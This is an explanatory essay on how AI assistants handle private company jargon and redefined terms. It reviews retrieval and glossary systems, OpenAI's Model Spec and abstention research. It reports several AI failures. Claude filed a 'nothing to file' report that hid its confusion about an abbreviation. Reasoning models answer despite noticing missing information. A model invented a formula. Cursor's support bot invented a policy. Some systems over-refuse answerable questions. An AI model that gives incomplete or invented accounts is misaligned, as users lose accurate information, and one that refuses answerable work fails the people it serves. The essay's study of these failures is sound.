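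Part of the gain from the other two versions may come from matching words. On the smaller synthetic set, choosing the option that shared the most words with the drafted explanation gave the right answer 68.6% of the time. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where none of the three texts pointed to an option through shared words. Accuracy there rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the original wording and fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation. The source therefore helps even without word matching, though the full set may exaggerate the benefit.

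Definitions also make confidence more informative. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence. Without definitions, Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66 on the synthetic, Reddit and contract questions. With drafted definitions, the AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. The comparison isn't exact, because the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong. But it suggests that confidence is most useful once the assistant has the definition.

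Letting a model approve its own definitions would be unwise. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked five models whether definitions from an international standard were correct. Most were good at catching altered definitions, but they also rejected many correct ones. Models have even less information for checking a company's private definitions than for checking published ones.

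### Definitions help less in real contracts

On the 1,500 contract questions, adding the contract's own definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

A contract definition often depends on something else in the document. For example, applying the definition of "Trademarks" also requires the list in Exhibit A. In one question that Wu and Xiao reviewed, the necessary exhibit had been blacked out of the public copy. They also had a model sort the 157 remaining errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to the everyday meaning, 50 to missing or insufficient information, and 39 to defects in the question. Nobody has confirmed these labels, so they are only a rough guide.

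Results were more encouraging on the separate set of 671 contract questions. The contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, while an explanation drafted from that wording raised it to only 90.3%. The definitions may have helped so much more here because Wu and Xiao built this set around them. The finding that about half the errors remain therefore comes from one set of questions, and the proportion could be quite different in a company's own documents.

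The original wording gave better results, which is a reason to store definitions word for word. Accuracy on the Reddit questions was also higher with the community's own entry (93.2%) than with a drafted version (79.0%). That comparison somewhat favours the community's entry, because the model that wrote the questions had seen it.

Even an exact definition can lose its effect when other text in the prompt conflicts with it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to treat one word as if it meant another, such as "mouse" for "letter". A later sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense weakened the instruction, and one that used "letter" in its ordinary sense reversed its effect. They tested only Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small and old model, and newer ones may do better. Still, company documents often use "active"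 in its everyday sense, and a search could easily place such a sentence after the RDR's definition in the prompt.

### Search often misses the definition

An assistant that searches documents may never see the definition. Wu and Xiao tried several search methods on the contracts, each returning eight passages per question, and those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The contracts contain formal definitions, so search would presumably do worse at a company that defined "active" in a meeting three years ago.

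A search system usually picks passages that resemble the question. The question about a similar name resembles the clause on reporting, but it has little in common with a sentence defining "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of legal search. Because the system judges each fragment separately, it can return a relevant clause without the surrounding rules that determine its meaning.

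One remedy is to look up definitions automatically. On 1,200 contract questions, Wu and Xiao got 82.1% accuracy with ordinary search and 88.2% when they also supplied the definition of every defined term they detected. A considerable advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, which is unreliable.

A document index can make this easier. *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records where a contract defines its terms and how clauses refer to one another. A model uses the index to choose what to read. On all 18 answerable questions in a small test, a judging model rated the index-using model's answers level with those from a model given all the documents. A tie could also mean that both answers were equally wrong, and the researchers work for Syntheia, which sells such an index.

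A company also has to handle conflicting definitions, since its sales and finance teams may define "active customer" differently. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a tool for regulations that copies definitions word for word, links each to its source clause, and shows all of them when a term has several. Wu and Xiao likewise recommend storing a definition with its source, its scope and links to anything it refers to. A company glossary that did this could show the assistant that the RDR's definition of "active" applies to the RDR and perhaps nowhere else.

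### Finding hard test questions with a small model

A company that wants to test its assistant on private terms needs questions that the assistant might get wrong. Wu and Xiao found a cheap way to choose them. They gave a small open model each question without the definition and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct option. The risk score is

R = 1 − (probability of the correct option)

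Suppose a test includes the question "Is Larkspur active?" and the correct answer is "no". If the small model gives "no" a probability of 0.1, the question scores 0.9. Something about the question makes the wrong answer much more likely, and a larger model may well make the same mistake.

On the synthetic questions, scores from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. The AUROC was 0.699 for the smallest version, which has half a billion parameters, and 0.867 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On contracts, Wu and Xiao scored 6,529 questions, divided them into five bands by score and had GPT-5.6 Terra answer 300 from each. The model got 1.0% wrong in the lowest band and 52.3% in the highest. They estimate that the top two bands hold 23% of the questions but 66% of the errors, so a company could save a lot of work by reviewing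 those bands first. The Trademarks question scored higher than 99.7% of the others.

A high score does not show that a private definition made a question hard, so someone still has to read the question to find the cause. The scores also distinguished errors from correct answers when words had their usual meanings, with an AUROC of 0.921 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though that figure is based on only 21 errors.

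The method cannot warn users while they are talking to an assistant, because calculating the score requires the correct answer. Without the answer, the small model can provide only its own uncertainty. On redefined words, that uncertainty predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.537 and GPT-6 Astra's with 0.523, both close to chance.

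## A sales agent that noticed an unknown abbreviation and did not ask

A model is more likely to notice an unfamiliar abbreviation than a redefined word, but it may still not tell anyone. Raghavan, Nychis and Murty describe such a case in *X-SYNTH* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to read a log of what a salesperson had done on a computer and propose any new business opportunities that belonged in the company's sales platform. One log concerned an account called XGS Private Ltd. At 17:38 the seller, Kev, received an email from Kumar with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached.

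The paper summarizes Claude's reasoning in a short list of points. Claude understood the account, the customer records Kev had looked up and the email thread. It marked FZ as unknown, possibly a document type, a system or a step in a process. It was also unsure whether PO meant purchase order, project owner or something specific to the team. It then reported, "No new leads or business opportunities are to be filed."

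According to the researchers, FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record, and PO meant purchase order. Kumar was asking for the kind of record Claude was supposed to propose.

Claude's report was a wrong answer, though it could pass for caution. Claude had not established that there was nothing to file, because it had not understood the most important email in the log. If it had abstained, it would have said that it did not understand the email. Kev would have seen the same report after a day of routine work, so it gave him no reason to look at the email again.

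### Whether Claude could have asked

Claude probably had no way to ask. In the test, each system received a log and returned a list of proposed opportunities, which could be empty. The paper mentions no way to send a question to Kev, Kumar or anyone else. It doesn't include the prompt, so this is not certain, but the failure to ask seems to be largely due to the set-up.

The scoring would not have rewarded a question either. Raghavan and colleagues built 302 test cases from the recorded activity of five people in sales and client roles at an unnamed Fortune 500 company. In 210 cases, the person later filed an opportunity, and in the other 92 they filed nothing. For the 210, the researchers deleted the filing from the log and checked whether the system proposed something similar. Replying "What does FZ mean?" would have counted as a missed opportunity, just as silence did.

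A flagged guess might have scored better. The paper treats both abbreviations as impossible to work out from their letters, which is fair for FZ. But "purchase order" is the usual business meaning of PO, Claude had thought of it, and the email came with a contract. Claude could have proposed this:

"Kumar has asked Kev to create an 'FZ' for what looks like a purchase order. I don't know what an FZ is, but the attached contract may need recording as a new opportunity."

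Kev would probably have known at once what to do with that.

### How X-SYNTH arrived at "Formal Zone"

X-SYNTH, the researchers' own system, read the same email and used records of Kev's earlier work to recommend filing a new opportunity with the details in the contract.

The system keeps a rolling profile of each employee, which the researchers call a Digital Twin Signature. The profile covers which areas of work the person focuses on, their usual habits, what they seem to be responsible for, and how the past few days differ from normal.

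When a request arrives, X-SYNTH first decides whose activity is relevant. For each of those people, it then chooses a mix of seven "attention filters", which are different ways of judging what matters. One filter favours items that the person spent a long time on, another favours items they kept returning to, and a third looks for items they should have read but didn't. The system then scores each item:

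weight = importance under the filters × relevance to the request

The system multiplies the two, so an item needs a reasonable score on both. A document that Kev read for an hour gets a low weight if it has nothing to do with the request. The highest-scoring items go to a language model, with notes on why the system chose them, and the model writes the recommendation.

For the XGS email, X-SYNTH inferred the meaning of FZ from 47 earlier interactions in Kev's profile, and the meaning of PO from his previous messages with Kumar. The paper does not list the 47 interactions. One of them may have spelled out "Formal Zone", or the system may have inferred the meaning from what Kev usually did after such requests, which would be more impressive but easier to get wrong. Either way, the company's records contained enough information to explain FZ.

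Across all 302 cases, X-SYNTH helped a lot but still made many mistakes.

| System | Real opportunities found, of 210 | False proposals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini with X-SYNTH | 120 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with X-SYNTH | 130 | 30 |

By the paper's counts, 50 of Claude's 70 unaided proposals (71%) were false. With X-SYNTH, 30 of its 160 proposals (18.8%) were false. The abstract gives the unaided figure as 90.5%, but that is the share of real opportunities that Claude missed.

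All three researchers work for Workfabric AI, the company that built X-SYNTH. They attribute much of the improvement to company vocabulary, but their only evidence is the FZ trace. They don't report how many of Claude's 190 misses involved an unknown term. In their other detailed example, Claude missed an opportunity because it saw only one day of a seller's activity and the evidence was spread over four days. The FZ trace therefore shows that an unknown term can lead to a miss, but not how often this happens.

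X-SYNTH also depends on recording what employees do and see on their screens throughout the day. Many companies would reasonably hesitate to do that just to decode abbreviations.

### What the developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It doesn't govern Claude, but it covers missing information in detail. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should first look in the context and in trusted sources, such as the user's files, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should attempt the task and mention what further information would help.

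Three of OpenAI's examples show how this is meant to work.

| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another | Ask which Rochester |
| Give the roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the user's history makes it clear | Assume the San Francisco Giants |
| Explain what the pills in a blurry photo are for | Ask for the name of the medication | Refuse, or guess ibuprofen |

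The pill bottle example is the closest to a private term, because the assistant lacks a fact that the user can probably supply. OpenAI counts both a guess and a bare refusal as failures in that example.

The rule behind the other two examples is harder to find. Both names have several public meanings, yet OpenAI prefers that the assistant guess which Rochester the user means but ask which Giants. The reason may be that one Rochester is much more likely than the rest, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in the document. An assistant that reads "RDR" has to decide for itself which example is more similar.

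OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone is not enough to decide whether a guess is worth making, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. The ranking also leaves out clarifying questions.

OpenAI's rules on unfinished work are firmer. If the assistant cannot carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly and do whatever else it can. It should be open about what it knows and how confident it is, and should not deliberately leave out anything that would change the user's understanding of the truth. Only an explicit instruction can override this honesty rule, whereas context alone can override the advice on when to ask. Claude's report fell short of this standard because it didn't mention FZ, although the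 trace contains no sign that the omission was deliberate.

OpenAI's advice on asking questions has an exception for output that another program will read. In that case, the assistant should keep to the required format and proceed despite some ambiguity instead of asking questions. If this applied to the X-SYNTH test, the rules would favour proposing the opportunity with a description that states the uncertainty about FZ.

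OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That could help with private terms, since a user may have explained them before.

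The revision still leaves the model to choose between asking and assuming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification when needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's published constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI emphasizes principles and rules of action. The constitution therefore presumably leaves at least as much to the model's judgement as OpenAI's approach does.

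A company also can't assume that a model follows its developer's rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Suppose an assistant has searched for an answer to the Larkspur request. It has found that the customer is paying, but not how the RDR defines "active". OpenAI's rules would support a reply like this:

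"Larkspur is a paying customer, but I couldn't find the RDR's definition of 'active'. Larkspur counts if paying is enough, but it may not if the definition also depends on usage. Do you know the definition, or who looks after the report?"

The reply includes what the assistant found and what is missing. Its last question is useful even to a new employee, who may not know the definition but can probably find out who runs the report.

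### Models often notice a gap and answer anyway

Claude noticed that it was missing something, but its final report didn't reflect this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do something similar.

The researchers gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices. The model is asked how many slices are left but isn't told how many there were at the start. Other questions, on history, mathematics, advanced science and medical diagnosis, came from four parts of AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models abstain when they should.

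A language model judged whether each response had recognized the gap and, separately, whether the final answer abstained. Asking for clarification counted as abstaining. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about 96% of the time.

Gu and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They also tried a prompt telling the models to first check whether they had all the necessary information and to state explicitly if anything was missing.

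| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Share of noticed gaps that led to abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, told to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, told to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |

Without the prompt, both models still answered about 60% of the time when they noticed that they lacked the information to do so. Failing to notice was more common. Out of every 100 incomplete questions, DeepSeek did not notice the missing information in about 55, and noticed but answered anyway in about 27.

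The prompt helped a lot, and any company can try a similar one. It slightly lowered accuracy on questions that did contain enough information, from 91.8% to 89.1% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen. It may also help less with redefined words, since a model could check the Larkspur request and still take "active" in its ordinary sense.

Gu and colleagues also trained the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Both models then abstained over 99% of the time when they noticed a gap, but accuracy on complete questions fell further, to 86.8% for DeepSeek and 93.4% for Qwen.

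Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Without the prompt or extra training, the two models wrote an average of more than 2,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per incomplete question. According to Gu and colleagues, models often return to the missing fact several times and try assumptions about it before settling on an unsupported answer.

Reasoning training reduced abstention in AbstentionBench, possibly because such training often uses mathematics and programming problems that all have solutions. A model trained on them is rewarded for reaching an answer and gets little practice at abstaining. The experiment by Gu and colleagues cannot test this explanation because it didn't include versions of the two models from before their reasoning training.

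Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found evidence in models' internal activity that a question was unanswerable. Gu and colleagues found such evidence in readable text, which is easier to use. A second model could read an agent's reasoning, list the terms the agent marked as unknown, and check whether the final report mentions them. That check would have caught the missing FZ. But it requires access to the reasoning, and OpenAI shows users and outside developers at most a summary of the hidden reasoning that some of its models produce.

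### When to ask and when to state an assumption

The agent had good reason to ask about FZ. Kumar had used the term and Kev had seen it many times, so either could have explained it in one line. The agent could also have saved the explanation and used it the next time an email mentioned an FZ, so one interruption might have prevented many errors.

Frequent questions from an agent quickly become a burden. The people in the X-SYNTH study each generated about 1,000 recorded interactions a day, so an agent that had a question about just 1% of them would interrupt each person ten times a day. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can get them into the habit of approving everything. Users would then answer important questions as carelessly as trivial ones.

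A user who doesn't know the answer may guess instead of admitting it. If the assistant then saves that guess as the company's definition, it will repeat the mistake to everyone else. It is safer to let people reply "I don't know" and to record who supplied each definition. Asking who would know is often better than asking what the term means.

Some agents work overnight or in the background, with nobody available to answer questions. They can still leave a question with their results and continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI recommends asking while doing preliminary work where possible. It also wants the user and the assistant to agree in advance on what the assistant may do alone and when it must pause. For example, a company could let its sales agent draft records that contain unknown terms but require a person to approve them before the agent submits them.

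An agent that doesn't ask can still state its assumption and continue. This works well when a mistake is easy to undo. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. In the FZ case, an agent could have drafted an opportunity record with the note "This assumes that an FZ is a new opportunity record." If the assumption was wrong, Kev could have deleted the draft in a few seconds.

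An agent that doesn't know a term may also be unable to tell whether a step is reversible. If an FZ had been a form that released goods to the customer, creating one could have been hard to undo. An agent should therefore limit itself to actions whose effects it understands. It can safely draft a note whatever FZ means, but it should not press a "Create FZ" button to learn what it does.

Stating an assumption also protects only readers who can tell when it is wrong. Kev would have spotted a mistaken explanation of FZ immediately. A new employee who reads "assuming that 'active' means paying" may accept it, and will probably leave the assumption out when they copy "Larkspur: active" into the RDR. The entry would be easy to correct, but only if somebody noticed the mistake, so the assistant should ask what "active" means before giving an answer that will go into the report.

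## Looking up jargon before searching: Western Digital's system

A company can also give an assistant the meaning of its jargon before the assistant searches for an answer. Western Digital, which makes data-storage devices, tried this with a system for its engineers. As An, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Golden-Retriever*, the system finds the jargon in a question, looks it up in a dictionary and adds the definitions to the question before searching the company's documents. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later systems use the same idea.

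### Why the lookup comes first

One example is a question about the "PUC architecture" of Samsung or Hynix memory chips. PUC stands for "Peripheral Under Cell", a layout that puts a chip's control circuits beneath its memory cells. An ordinary RAG system wrongly expanded the abbreviation as "Process-Unit-Controller", which sounds just as plausible for chip design. PUC is not strictly a private term, since the question is about other companies' chips, but a system could misinterpret a private abbreviation in the same way.

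A RAG system searches for passages that resemble the question, so a misread term can lead it to the wrong passages. Two well-known methods, Corrective RAG and Self-RAG, are meant to improve the response after the search, but An and colleagues argue that this is too late. A check might discard a passage about process controllers, but it would not supply the missing one about Peripheral Under Cell (PUC). The check may also miss the problem, because a model that misreads PUC will also rate the passage about controllers as relevant.

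This argument is convincing, although An and colleagues didn't test either method. A good check could perhaps detect the unexplained abbreviation and send the system to a dictionary, but the system would then be doing the same lookup after a wasted search.

### From question to search

Western Digital's documents include slides, tables and images, which are hard to search. The system first extracts their text and splits it into chunks. A language model then summarizes each chunk as an expert in the field might, and the system adds the summaries to the document store.

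When an engineer asks a question, the system takes five steps:

1. A language model lists the jargon and abbreviations in the question.
2. The model picks the context of the question from a list prepared in advance. "RAG", for example, means something different in genetics.
3. Ordinary program code looks up each term in the dictionary, which holds full names, descriptions and notes.
4. The code combines the original question, the context and the definitions in a template.
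5. The RAG system searches with this longer question and writes an answer.

For the Larkspur request, the first step would probably list "Larkspur" and "RDR". With both terms explained, the rewritten question would share more words with the report's documentation than the original, so the search might even find the page that defines "active".

An and colleagues use a model for the first step because exact matching would miss misspelled terms and terms that aren't in the dictionary yet. They use code for the lookup because a database query written by a model could be faulty or unsafe.

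### When the dictionary has no entry

If the dictionary has no entry for a term, the system replies that it cannot answer because information is missing. It names the term and tells the user to check the spelling or ask the "knowledge base manager" to add it. If RDR were missing, the reply might be:

"I can't answer this because 'RDR' isn't in the dictionary. Please check the spelling, or ask the knowledge base manager to add it."

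This reply is much more useful than "I don't know", which leaves the user unsure whether they mistyped something, asked an unclear question or asked about something the documents don't cover. Even a new employee who doesn't know what RDR means can follow the advice. If the manager adds the term, the next person to ask will get an answer. The reply also avoids claiming that the RDR does not exist.

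Another advantage is that the fallback does not depend on the model's confidence. Code can detect an empty lookup every time, as long as the model listed the term. In Pillai's test, which left this to the model's judgement, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs, even though its list of approved measures did not include it.

The fallback also has weaknesses. It doesn't ask the user what the term means, although the user may know and the manager may take days to reply. It could also lead the assistant to decline questions it could answer, since a term missing from the dictionary can be fully explained in the documents. Pillai saw a similar problem in a system that received descriptions of only some of a database's tables. The system often rejected answerable questions because it could not find the relevant measure.

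The system would probably do better to search anyway, flag any answer as uncertain and ask the user about the missing term. An and colleagues don't report how often the fallback appeared or whether anyone contacted the manager.

### Results on the engineers' quizzes

The main test used 58 multiple-choice questions from six quizzes in Western Digital's training material for new engineers. Each model took every quiz five times, and the table gives its average total score.

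| Model | Alone | With ordinary RAG | With Golden-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.2 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Shisa (based on Llama 3 70B) | 21.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |

Golden-Retriever raised Llama's score from 47% with ordinary RAG to 66%, but the improvement varied between quizzes. On one, Llama already got all ten questions right with ordinary RAG. On another, it scored 3.6 out of ten on its own, 2.0 with ordinary RAG and 6.0 with Golden-Retriever, so searching without the dictionary seems to have lowered its score.

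It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the dictionary, because Golden-Retriever also added summaries to the document store. An and colleagues did not test the two separately, and they don't say whether the ordinary RAG system could search the summaries.

Many of the published sample questions are also about general chip engineering, such as the causes of electromigration. Others depend on company knowledge, such as one about which task is not the "ACT team's" responsibility. The test is therefore evidence for the system as a whole, but weaker evidence for how it handles private terms.

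In a second test, An and colleagues made up abbreviations such as "KPU" and "MUBO" and put one to five of them into each question to see whether the models could find them. Llama and Mixtral found them all in 70% to 100% of questions, and Shisa in 50% to 100%, depending on how many there were. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, so each may come from only about ten questions.

In some of the errors, the model added a public meaning while identifying jargon, the step that is supposed to prevent this. When asked to list the jargon in a question about "GTC", Llama returned both "GTC" and "Good Till Cancelled", a term from share trading. Shisa added "Internet Explorer" to "IE". Llama and Mixtral also treated "ES/NIRE/MUBO" as a single term, which would not appear in a dictionary that lists the three separately.

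### The first step can miss redefined words

The abbreviations in this test were all in capital letters, so the test does not show whether a model would list an ordinary word like "active". It probably wouldn't, in which case the system would not look the word up, even if the dictionary defined it, and the fallback would not appear either.

A company could fix part of this by also comparing every word in the question with the dictionary. Exact matching would find "active" if the dictionary had an entry for it, and the model would still catch misspelled and unlisted abbreviations. This seems worth trying, because supplying the definition of every detected term improved accuracy on Wu and Xiao's contract questions. It would sometimes add a definition that doesn't apply, such as when someone mentions an "active discussion", and the system would still miss redefined words that have no entry.

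### Later work on glossaries and definitions

*Telco-oRAG*, a 2025 system for questions about telecommunications standards, also expands abbreviations and adds definitions before searching. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) instead trains the question-rewriting model on the documents themselves. According to *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025), company vocabulary changes so quickly that trained search models soon become outdated. This is a reason to prefer a dictionary, because someone can correct an entry in a minute.

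Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested a glossary at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. They report in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that an assistant in everyday use had interpreted acronyms such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently between sessions, and so had often referred to the wrong part of the equipment.

They then asked GPT-5 the same troubleshooting question 100 times with and without a 20-entry glossary. GPT-5 judged its own answers, and rated the one with the glossary better 77 times, about the same 22 times and worse once. Nobody compared the answers with a known correct diagnosis, so these ratings are only weak evidence that the glossary made them more accurate.

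Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a model follow the definitions it is given. Their system, *AgentOnto*, answers questions about databases using a structured set of definitions similar to a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a semantic layer as a formal link between business concepts and the tables and columns of a database. The model first writes a plan that refers to specific definitions. The system checks that the plan follows them before turning it into a database query. It can also ask for clarification or report that it cannot support a request.

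Pan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same definitions with and without this process.

| | Definitions in the prompt only | Plan checked against definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 51.4% | 95.9% |
| Returned results that were wrong | 50.9% | 5.5% |

Of the 606 requests, 150 needed clarification or could not be supported, so always returning a number would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. The test used public data on economic development and air quality, and a company's own data could be messier. The gap is still large enough to suggest that Golden-Retriever should check its answers too, since it adds definitions to the question but never checks that the answer follows them.

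Checking may also make the remaining failures less harmful. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 benchmark by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Models that used the layer typically failed by refusing to answer, whereas models that wrote their own queries failed by confidently giving wrong numbers.

### Where the dictionary comes from

An and colleagues do not explain how Western Digital built its dictionary. A company could ask its experts to write one, but large companies have thousands of terms. *Guess Me if You Can* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a dictionary built automatically from Microsoft's internal text.

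In a sample of 1,000 documents from a Microsoft question-and-answer forum, only 7% of acronyms appeared in the same document as their full meaning, so a reader who didn't know an acronym would usually have to look elsewhere. Even that might not settle the meaning, because "SP" could be Service Pack, SharePoint or Surface Pro, and "AI" could be artificial intelligence or Asset Intelligence, a mostly internal term.

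Li and colleagues found possible meanings by looking for phrases whose initials matched an acronym and that appeared with it in at least one document. They added public meanings from sources such as Wikipedia. They collected 5,287 acronyms with 17,258 possible meanings, or just over three each, from 300,000 forum pages and 6.8 million posts on an internal social network.

They then trained a program to choose between the meanings from the surrounding words. This normally requires people to label many examples. They avoided that by taking sentences that contained a full phrase, such as "Code Analysis", and replacing it with its acronym, "CA", so that the original phrase served as the right answer. If the program's confidence in its best choice was low, it checked the most common public meaning, and if confidence in that was also low, it returned nothing.

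Five experts checked 2,000 of the collected pairs and judged 94.5% to be valid. They also listed every meaning they could think of for 100 acronyms, and the collection contained all 230 meanings. However, Microsoft had millions of documents to work with, and a small company may never have spelled out some of its acronyms in writing.

The method also expands acronyms without defining them. It could find that RDR stands for "retention and downgrade report", but not that the report requires a login within 28 days. It would not explain Larkspur, which isn't an acronym. Li and colleagues also left out acronym detection, so a user or another program has to supply the acronyms.

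Daly and Hederman (2025), in *JARGES*, looked for a wider range of jargon at a large university. Their program compares how prominent a word is in the university's documents with how prominent it is in general English. It keeps words whose prominence differs greatly, if people have also typed them into the university's search engine. This can find some redefined words, such as "Blackboard", the university's online learning system, and "Atrium", a place for student events.

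The program missed "Hilary", the name of an academic term, because the word was about as prominent in general English as in the university's writing. It could easily miss "active" for the same reason. It found 53 (42%) of the 126 terms in the university's "jargon buster". It would therefore be useful for suggesting dictionary entries, but a company would still need to ask its staff.

Daly and Hederman also used a language model to suggest related words for each term. For "forum", the name of a university restaurant, it correctly suggested "cafe" and "restaurant". Adding a jargon score did not improve the ranking of search results. However, the test covered only 20 common queries, few of which involved jargon, and the existing ranking was close to perfect.

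### Keeping the entries right

A wrong dictionary entry can do harm because the assistant will repeat it with the company's apparent approval. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) propose that every entry have a version and an owner, as well as the source and scope that Wu and Xiao recommend recording. In their example, "DISCH" in a sensor name refers to the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler, but to a position after the heating or cooling coil on another. A single definition would be wrong for one of the machines and could send a technician out with the wrong diagnosis.

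Teams can disagree in a similar way. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes broadband companies whose billing and network departments report different subscriber counts. It recommends one official definition of an active subscriber, with clear rules for trial, pending and suspended accounts. A single definition makes sense for a figure the whole company shares, but it would not work for DISCH, because both meanings are correct. If the dictionary lists both, Golden-Retriever's context step could choose between them, although users' questions rarely state the context.

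Definitions also change. Suppose the company shortens the login period for "active" from 28 days to 14 in October. An assistant asked about the Q3 report still needs the old definition, so the dictionary should keep it with the dates when it applied. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) makes the related point that a change to a business rule needs its own version number, separate from the file format's.

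Copies of a definition can also become outdated. *REGAL* (2026) warns that a company may change how it calculates a measure without updating the assistant's prompts or the descriptions of its tools. It suggests generating the tools and their descriptions from a single registry, so nobody has to remember to update each copy.

Because even a correct change can have side effects, Pan and colleagues test each proposed change on questions whose answers should change and on others whose answers should stay the same. In a small test with 22 corrections, this method got all 29 targeted questions right and preserved all the answers that had been right before. Simply adding the corrections to the prompt fixed 89.7% of the targeted questions and preserved 89.3% of the previously right answers. A company could test its own changes this way with a few dozen questions for its most important terms.

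Somebody still has to approve the changes, and Akhtar and Freeman warn that reviewers may approve an AI system's suggestions with a single click, leaving no record of what they checked. They suggest recording the evidence, the reviewer's edits, and the version of the glossary used for each decision. If an entry later turns out to be wrong, the company can then find the decisions that relied on it. They have not measured whether this improves decisions or how much work it adds.

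Golden-Retriever's fallback could help the dictionary's manager decide what to add, since it shows which missing terms people needed. It cannot reveal outdated entries, because looking them up still succeeds. Owners would have to review entries regularly, starting with terms that appear in important reports.

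## Questions a company's documents do not answer

A dictionary or a search can supply only what somebody has written down. In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, emailed customer support because the tool had been logging them out when they switched between computers. They received a reply from "Sam" that nobody at the company had written. It said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy and, according to eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

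There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly among developers, some of whom said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a company co-founder, apologized on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, adds that the logouts seem to have come from a bug that appeared on slow connections. The company fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

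Nobody has publicly explained why the bot invented the policy. Truell called the email an incorrect response but did not say what instructions the bot had or whether it had searched any documents. The AI Incident Database lists the developer of the bot's language model as unknown. Truell mentioned that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions. The bot may have read about that change and built a policy around it, but this is a guess.

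Truell was still investigating the logouts when he apologized, so the company's documents could hardly have given the bot a correct explanation. The bot should have said that it didn't know the cause and passed the email to a person.

The company kept using AI for support. That December, Truell said that an AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees use private terms far more than customers do, so a system like this will often receive questions that the company's documents don't answer.

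### Three benchmarks with very different scores

A question is unanswerable when its answer is not in the documents the system can search. Three benchmarks measure how often models decline to answer such questions.

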